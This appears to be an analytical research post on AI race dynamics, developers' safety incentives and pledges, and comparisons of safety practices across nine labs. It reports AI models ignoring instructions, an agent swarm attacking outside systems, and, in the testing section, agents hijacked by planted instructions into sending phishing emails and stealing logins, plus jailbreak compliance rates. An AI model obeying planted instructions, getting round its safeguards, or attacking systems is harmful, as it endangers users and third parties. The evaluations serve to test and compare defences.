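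Ding and Li include chemicals among the industries where Chinese safety has improved, but China has continued to have deadly chemical accidents. Explosions at a warehouse for dangerous goods in Tianjin killed 173 people in 2015, and an explosion at a chemical plant in Jiangsu province killed 78 in 2019. An association that can closely watch a few hundred reactors would struggle to do the same for many thousands of chemical plants and warehouses, most of which belong to companies that few people abroad have heard of.

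### Would China have improved anyway?

All three industries had become safer before Ding and Li chose them. Such cases can show how an association might have helped, but not how often associations fail or whether industries without one do just as well. Chinese coal mining is a useful comparison because a disaster in a Chinese mine does little harm to the reputation of mines abroad. According to official figures, accidents killed nearly 7,000 Chinese coal miners in 2002 and fewer than 300 in 2020. The government closed thousands of small mines, and the country grew richer. Government pressure and growing wealth could also explain part of the improvement in nuclear power and aviation.

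The lack of interviews with Chinese participants makes it harder to separate these causes. Foreign participants can describe what an association offered, but Chinese managers would know better whether they changed their practices because of a WANO review, a Chinese government order or a French supplier's manual.

Chinese incident data are limited too, and each country reports its own nuclear events. In June 2021 CNN revealed that the French company Framatome had asked the US government for help with a fuel problem at the Taishan plant in Guangdong. The Chinese regulator said only afterwards that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged. EDF, the plant's French part-owner, said it would have shut the reactor down if it were in France, and the Chinese operator shut it down at the end of July. China also published no cause for its 2022 airliner crash in the following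 three years. Officials can keep small events and embarrassing explanations quiet, but they could hardly hide a major reactor accident, because other countries can detect the radiation, as Sweden did after Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident.

China's record may also be a poor guide to its next decade. Xinhua's *Hualong One nuclear power unit starts operation in south China* (2026) projects that the country will have more than 100 commercial reactors in operation by 2030. With 100 reactors, it would add as many reactor-years about every four years as it did in its whole history up to 2020. An IAEA team that reviewed the Chinese regulator discussed a staff shortage caused by the surge in reactors, and the team's leader said the regulator would have to recruit and train a significant number of people. Many of China's reactor inspectors will therefore soon be new to the job, even though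 the country is no longer new to nuclear power.

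## Do AI developers who are behind have reason to spend less on safety?

Chinese airlines and reactor operators may have become safer partly because one company's accident hurts its whole industry. Waltz expected nuclear states to be careful because carelessness could get them destroyed. Both arguments depend on who bears the harm from an accident. AI developers bear only part of the harm they cause, so a developer slightly behind the leader can have a selfish reason to skimp on safety. A developer far behind has less reason to skimp, because it wouldn't win the race even if it did.

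### What carries over from nuclear weapons

A state that provokes nuclear retaliation loses its own cities. If an AI model helps criminals shut down a country's hospitals, its developer may lose customers, pay fines and face lawsuits, but the patients bear most of the harm. The developer also can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $20 billion caused $500 billion of damage, the courts could take everything it had and others would still bear 96% of the cost.

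Incentives may matter more for AI safety than for nuclear accidents, which nobody chooses to have. An AI company decides how many weeks to test a model before release, and it knows roughly how much each week costs.

The worst disasters would harm a developer's owners and staff along with everyone else, but this may not deter the developer from racing. In *The Suicide Region* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disaster that strikes everyone cancels out of each developer's calculation, because a developer that stays out of the race suffers from it too. The paper concludes that the race will stop only if developers themselves have to bear the losses from ruin. That conclusion seems too strong for a developer whose own choices noticeably change the chance of disaster, but it fits better if a developer expects its rivals to continue whatever it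 does.

Being behind also matters less with nuclear weapons than with AI. Waltz thought a few surviving warheads were enough to deter an attack, so a state with 100 doesn't have to catch up with one that has 5,000. By contrast, an AI company's customers can switch to a better model next month. The company can also go bankrupt, and managers who expect that have little to lose by gambling. On the other hand, governments can regulate companies much more easily than they can nuclear states, and rival companies can merge.

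AI models are far easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory, while someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. Poor security at a leading developer could therefore let people obtain a dangerous system without ever having learned to manage one.

A developer can also use distillation to copy much of a rival's capability without stealing the rival's weights. The developer sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

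Distillation can transfer skills such as programming without the original model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and training on the model's answers doesn't copy those programs. The original model may also refuse dangerous requests, but the follower can leave the refusals out of its training data. The follower could then have a nearly up-to-date model without having done the safety work, like a state that bought a bomb without the locks. The follower could add its own safeguards, but that would take money and time.

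### What the race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

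A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, each team knows only its own capability, *c*. With *n* teams, a team then chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is lower. For two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), this is *c*/2, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team takes fewer precautions but still loses, with a score of 0.2 against 0.5. Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so a weak team's recklessness does harm only if all the other teams are even weaker.

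If every team knows every other team's capability, the second team affects safety by limiting how much safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is big enough. Between bitter rivals (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1.

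The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, for bitter rivals whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The percentages aren't forecasts, but their pattern is interesting.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

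In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more, because a team that doesn't know its position can't tell that it is weak or that a rival is close. Real AI developers are nearer to the bottom row, since public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. But the model assumes that one team wins and everyone else drops out, while in the real market a developer in sixth place can still release a dangerous AI system.

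*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, covers states that can wait until they understand a technology better. A state that uses it early may gain an advantage over its rival but risks a disaster that harms both. A state far behind its rival waits, because even a reckless gamble would probably fail. A moderately hostile state also waits, because it can tolerate losing. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind is dangerous, because it could win by cutting corners on safety and, unless it catches up, has little hope of winning otherwise.

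In that case the shared risk falls if the follower catches up, since it no longer needs to gamble. But in the public-information version of *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is the most dangerous because the leader can't take precautions without endangering its lead. In both models, a follower far enough behind adds little risk, and hostility increases the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies rather than states, in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they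 took part in the race, so they may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

In the model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. This complicates Joe's argument that restricting China's access to chips may prevent an AI disaster, since a developer short of chips may cut safety work before anything else. But the model changes resources for all firms, so it can't show what would happen if only one country's firms had fewer chips.

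A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), recklessness is worst with two competitors. The temptation to be slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*<sup>2</sup>, where *N* is the number of competitors. This fraction falls from 0.25 for two competitors to about 0.10 for nine, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with many competitors. The result holds as long as the competitors value winning much less than survival.

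The two models differ because Polborn's earlier one assumes that the overall risk depends only on the most reckless developer. That assumption would make sense if AI had a hidden threshold of danger and the first developer to cross it doomed everyone, but it makes less sense for ordinary accidents, because each new developer adds another chance of one.

Under the same assumption, Polborn finds that a developer that is more careful than the most reckless one doesn't reduce the risk at all and hurts its own chances of winning. So in equilibrium all the developers choose the same level of safety, and the one that most wants to win determines that level. A single reckless newcomer could therefore lead all the others to choose less safety, provided it was a serious competitor.

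### When cutting safety pays

A simple calculation shows why the middle of the field may be the most tempted. A developer that cares only about its own expected gain will cut safety if

prize × gain in its chance of winning > its share of the harm × total harm × added risk.

Suppose the prize is $10 billion, a disaster would do $500 billion of harm, and cutting safety raises the risk of a disaster by one percentage point. Suppose cutting safety would also raise a close follower's chance of winning by five percentage points and the leader's by one, but wouldn't change a distant follower's. The added risk costs the world $5 billion on average.

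| Developer | Gain in chance of winning | What the gain is worth | It cuts safety if it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 point | $0.1 billion | less than 2% of the harm |
| Close follower | 5 points | $0.5 billion | less than 10% of the harm |
| Distant follower | none | nothing | no share, however small |

If each developer were worth $20 billion, it could bear at most 4% of the harm. The close follower would then cut safety and the leader would not, even if they were equally greedy. The follower would impose an expected $5 billion of harm on the world to gain $0.5 billion for itself. If it had to bear all of the harm, as a nuclear state roughly would after retaliation, it would cut safety only for a gain of more than 50 points.

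The leader may stop holding back once the follower has cut safety. Some of the follower's five extra points come from the leader's chances, and the leader might regain four of them by cutting safety too. It would then do so if it bore less than 8% of the harm, so a leader bearing 4% would cut safety.

A developer can also justify taking risks more easily when other developers are reckless. If others already create a 30% chance of the same disaster, an extra risk of one percentage point from the close follower raises the overall chance by only 0.7 points, because in 30% of cases the disaster would have happened anyway. The close follower would then cut safety if it bore less than about 14% of the harm.

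The ranking depends on invented figures. A leader that feared losing its position could gain as much from cutting safety spending as a close follower could, and a leader with a bigger business would also have more to lose from a disaster. The distant follower has no reason to skimp on safety in order to win, but it may still do so because it is short of money.

### Costs and savings for followers

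Some safety work costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, requires specialists, who don't charge small developers less. In a hypothetical example, a safety programme costing $50 million a year would take 1% of a leader's $5 billion budget but 25% of a small rival's $200 million budget. Even if both companies cared equally about safety, the small one would probably do less safety work.

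Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates what a full safety programme involves. To stop people using its models to make biological or chemical weapons, the company plans to vet trusted users, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, watch for new ways around its safeguards and keep using filters to screen conversations. Most of this work is ongoing. The policy also suggests that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work when deciding who must prove that their systems are safe. That would help small companies survive, but a small company with a very capable model could do as much damage as a big one.

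Followers save money in another way, because leaders publish some of their safety methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, was founded partly on the hope that other companies would adopt its methods, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

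His account is hard to check, and he has an interest in believing it, since it justifies running a company that speeds up a technology he considers dangerous. The account is also mostly about competition for staff and customers. A developer that can't hire the same people, or that sells mainly on price, would feel less of this pressure.

A developer who is behind can use a published safety method without paying to invent it, but still has to pay to run it. A better way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests can be cheap to copy. But a filter that checks every conversation uses computing power every day, and somebody has to keep updating it. Developers of open-weight models also can't make users keep the filter. Mistral told Axios that businesses using its open models can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).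 This is reasonable for a bank that wants to protect its customers, but a criminal who downloads the model won't add any.

Followers can also learn from other companies' failures at little cost. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that every frontier AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it, but warned that people might dismiss the attack as one company's failure. A follower could easily make that mistake, especially if its own models weren't yet capable of such an attack. Companies also learn less from each other when they keep their incidents secret.

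So followers are likely to do best on safeguards they can copy once and build into the model. They have the most reason to neglect safety work that needs specialist staff every day.

### Pause pledges that depend on rivals

Leading developers have weakened their promises to stop, and have cited competitors as a reason. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

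Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles Polborn's result about the most reckless competitor. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise because of what rivals might do.

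OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause less worrying, although OpenAI itself would judge whether they were met.

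The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the same trend at four of the nine developers they grade. According to Axios, they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, a change they called "moving the goalposts".

Competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that simply wants to keep making money, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is being used as one. Still, many people in the industry say the pressure is real. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole frontier together.

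A company's promise to be careful only if its rivals are can be at least as good as an unconditional one, because rivals who know about the condition have something to lose by being careless. In the University of Chicago model, a company that convincingly commits to slower, safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too. For that to work, rivals have to believe the promise and be able to check it. OpenAI's clause is different because it describes how OpenAI might loosen its rules if a rival is careless, without any promise in return if a rival is careful.

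Leading developers worry most about whoever is close behind them, so late entrants aren't the main source of this pressure. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the closest rival is usually the other. A late entrant matters once it is close enough to overtake the leaders or take their customers, and cheap copying and distillation can help it get that close sooner.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A leading AI developer can still slow down on its own, at least a little. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment,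 meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The six-week delay looks long compared with Anthropic's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

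The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue other research and keep improving their methods while they wait to start the training run. If the estimate is about right, Anthropic gained six weeks for security work without giving up much progress. That makes the delay worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that a leader would accept a delay that made it lose its position.

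As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The AI Futures Project expects this wait to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research. The wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

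Some readers of StanislavKrym's post were suspicious. One asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, which an outsider can't rule out. Another guessed that American companies felt freer to slow down because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, which were falling behind as a result. The commenter gave no evidence, but the reasoning fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. If the commenter is right, protecting a model against distillation not only weakens the follower but also makes the leader safer.

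Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the race models, this is high enmity, which makes a leader less willing to let a follower pass. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

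## How do the safety practices of later AI developers compare with the leaders'?

Later AI developers mostly get worse safety grades than the leaders, and government testers have found several of their models easier to misuse. This fits the argument that followers have more reason to skimp on safety. But most later developers also are Chinese, are short of money or publish their models' weights, and any of these could explain the gap just as well as their late start.

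### Nine companies, 37 indicators

The broadest comparison is an index by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. On its scale, a B is worth 3 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

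| Developer | Start | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B | B− |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− | C |
| Meta | 2013 | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | F | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba | 2017 | 0.87 | F | D− | D− | C− |
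| xAI | March 2023 | 0.65 | D− | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | 0.47 | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The table leaves out two domains, information sharing and existential safety. The second covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no developer got more than a D+ for it.

The leaders publish more evidence of risk assessment for their main models than later developers do. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with weapons. OpenAI ran several tests for biological risk on GPT-5.5 and let outside groups, including a US government centre, test it. The institute found no published assessment of biological risk for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, and no details of one for Z.ai's GLM-5.

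Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic uses the same test to judge how dangerous its models are, but Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability. A later developer may therefore already have some of the evidence it needs for a risk assessment without having done one.

The leaders' C+ is also a weak grade. None of the nine developers ran a controlled trial of how much its main model helps people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

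### Does the score follow the founding date?

Spearman's rank correlation is a simple way to check. Rank the companies by when they started and again by their score, and call the difference between a company's two ranks *d*. For *n* companies, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*<sup>2</sup>) / (*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)).

It equals 1 if earlier starters always score better, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if later starters always score better.

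For these nine companies, the squared differences add up to 40, so the correlation is 1 − 240/720, or about 0.67. Anthropic contributes 25 of the 40 because it was the sixth to start and has the best score. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.88. If the order of the scores were unrelated to the founding dates, a correlation of at least 0.67 would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

The correlation does not depend heavily on how we date the entrants. It is 0.73 if we date Alibaba from its Qwen models in 2023 instead of its research academy in 2017, and treat all four 2023 entrants as tied.

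Excluding Anthropic because of its founders' experience at OpenAI would also mean excluding Mistral and xAI, which drew founders from leading laboratories too. Mistral ranked last and xAI seventh, and they are two of the cases that make later developers look less safe. I would therefore put little weight on the 0.88.

Nationality is a bigger problem for the 0.67 correlation than chance. Five of the nine companies are American-owned, including the four with the best scores. Among those five, the correlation between founding date and score is only 0.10. Three Chinese companies are too few to show a pattern. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the American companies mostly starting earlier and mostly scoring higher, and nine cases are too few to separate the effect of founding date from that of nationality.

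The effects of lateness are also hard to separate from those of having less money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A safety programme costing $50 million a year would have taken nearly half of it. But money can't fully explain the differences in scores, since Alibaba is much richer than Z.ai and scored almost the same, and Meta scored half as much as Anthropic.

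A company's position in the race may predict its safety score better than its age does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most capable models and take the top three places, though they were sixth, third and first to start. Safety grades can also change quickly, which founding dates can't explain. In the six months since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

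### Grades for publishing

A company that does careful safety work in private will get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to take the companies' own reports as true. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and the grades for safety frameworks depend on what a company has published. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence.

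Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire, and they take the bottom four places. Careless companies are probably less likely to answer questionnaires, and the reviewers probably also had less to give these four credit for.

The current harms domain depends least on paperwork. It covers models' safety benchmark results, how well safeguards hold up, and the harm products have reportedly caused. In this domain, the correlation with founding date falls to about 0.52. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C−, ahead of Meta's D−, although Meta's laboratory is older than both. This is the index's clearest case of later developers beating an earlier one. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they expected, and marked Meta down partly for harm to children.

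Another count of publications makes the Chinese companies look much worse. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The 3.6% is also hard to interpret without the same count for American companies, and the list probably includes many minor variants that few developers anywhere would test separately. The figure of nine is more worrying, because results published after launch come too late for people deciding whether to use a model on its first day.

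### Chinese rules and institutes

The institute's reviewers attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation and gave the companies little credit for their own safety leadership. This seems a bit unfair, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law probably deserves some of the credit for their grades too. A rule that makes a product safer also benefits the public whether or not the company wanted to follow it.

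According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, China's national rules require companies that offer chatbots to the public to register their algorithms, carry out a security assessment before deployment, label AI-generated content, keep records of where training data came from and make models refuse certain requests. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or remove it from app stores. Many of the details are in technical standards that are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its binding duties, so in practice companies have to take them seriously.

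China's AI rules don't fully cover the most extreme risks. No binding national rule explicitly addresses the dangers of frontier AI or how to assess them. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls for regular testing for loss of control and for attention to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge, but companies don't have to follow it. A draft Shanghai standard lists weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities, but its testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. Shenzhen has a binding rule on assessing high-risk applications in advance, but it doesn't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba because those companies are based elsewhere.

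Chinese developers can also get help from several research bodies. One is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose founding dean, Yi Zeng, is one of the index's seven reviewers. In 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes that serves as its counterpart to the British and American government testers. The same year the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, which any developer could adopt instead of writing its own from scratch. Z.ai had still not published a framework by June 2026.

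Weak safeguards in Chinese models may reflect priorities as much as a lack of skill, since Chinese developers can restrict what their models say when the state makes it a priority. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, it found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, so someone had evidently worked to control its answers. However, stopping a determined attacker from extracting dangerous biological information is harder than avoiding political topics in ordinary conversation.

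### What testers found in the models

Testing the models directly avoids the problem that developers differ in what they publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing for the US government.

CAISI's first large comparison, in September 2025, found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse and hijack than American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on the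 DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

The US government had an interest in this result, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced by saying that "American AI dominates". But only an enormous slant in the choice of questions could explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

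CAISI's later findings were more mixed, which makes me more inclined to trust it. In July 2026 CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

| Test | GLM-5.2's result | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, using attacks already public | Never hijacked | Probably more robust than other open-weight models |
| Planted instructions, using attacks developed for each model | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models | Less robust than closed American models |
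| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak | |
| Ten tasks of building a working cyberattack, with no stated malicious purpose | Never refused | |
| Sensitive biological questions | Answered at a much higher rate than American models | Answered less often than other Chinese models |

GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier, and Opus 4.6 was among the American models in CAISI's safeguard and security tests. The tests therefore partly compare models of similar capability, as well as comparing Z.ai with the leaders at the time. Z.ai did worse than the American developers but much better than DeepSeek's result might have suggested, which is one reason not to treat "Chinese models" or "late entrants" as all alike.

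The setup favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with all the protections that ordinary customers get, including separate programs that screen conversations, but added no such programs to the open-weight models. This fairly represents what happens when someone downloads and runs GLM-5.2, but it may understate how safe Z.ai's own service is.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in tests, which was also GLM-5.2's main weakness. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) Kimi K3 was more capable of carrying out attacks than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American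 models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, it never gained full control of its target, whereas the best models did so about half the time.

Z.ai's next model was much more dangerous. In simulated tests, Anthropic's researchers found that attackers using simple methods could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so these results call for some caution. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an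 outside security firm. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. AsiaOne also reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

The testers used different attacks on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the results do not establish a decline. A model can refuse a blunt request and still help someone who describes the same work as routine security research.

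A low compliance rate also gives more protection when the developer can monitor users. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8% chance of working, someone who tried 30 times would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.92<sup>30</sup>) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also notice repeated failures and close the account before an attempt succeeds, but nobody can do that when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

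### Who can stop a release

Nuclear command has to keep officers from firing without permission. In an AI company, the opposite problem seems at least as likely: the chief executive releases a model that the safety staff think is dangerous, so it matters whether anyone can stop the chief executive.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked for this in the published frameworks and mostly didn't find it.

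| Developer | What is public about authority over a release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A named officer is responsible for the framework, and outsiders check procedures and review risk reports |
| OpenAI | A safety group gives advice, but the company's leaders can overrule it |
| Google DeepMind | It is unclear which body, if any, could halt a release without the executives |
| Meta | The framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions |
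| xAI | No defined decision-maker, advisory body or auditor |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | No published framework |

The leaders are ahead here, but not by as much as their overall scores suggest. Anthropic's arrangement is the most developed, but even there a company officer is responsible for deciding whether the company's own product is safe enough. The closest nuclear parallel is probably Britain, which relied on its officers and procedures instead of locks on its weapons. None of the nine developers has a real equivalent of India's system, in which no single organisation could use a nuclear weapon alone.

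Whistleblowing lets staff warn others about a release they can't stop, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat staff as their policies promised. The gap was widest at Meta, which had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases of retaliation. As with the accident records of new nuclear states, this could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody outside has heard about it.

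Governments can also order a company to suspend a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. A company can obey such an order because customers reach the model only through servers that it or its partners control. Chinese regulators can likewise suspend a public chatbot. In both countries, a suspension can stop a service but doesn't affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

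Outsiders know very little about how well companies guard weights they mean to keep secret. The institute couldn't grade this because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its dangerous-capability thresholds to a recognised scale of security levels, but this is a plan, so we still don't know whether a skilled thief would get in. Anthropic delayed a training run partly to secure its weights, which suggests that even a leader wasn't satisfied with its security. A late developer might be worse at guarding weights, or it might attract fewer thieves because its models are less valuable, but there isn't enough public evidence to know.

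### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up more control than a state with delegative control of its nuclear weapons. A British submarine captain can fire without a code but is still under orders and can face a court martial. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is bound to its developer only by a licence, and may be anonymous.

CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily the model could be misused, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks protects a company that uses it to handle email, but does little to stop a criminal with some technical skill.

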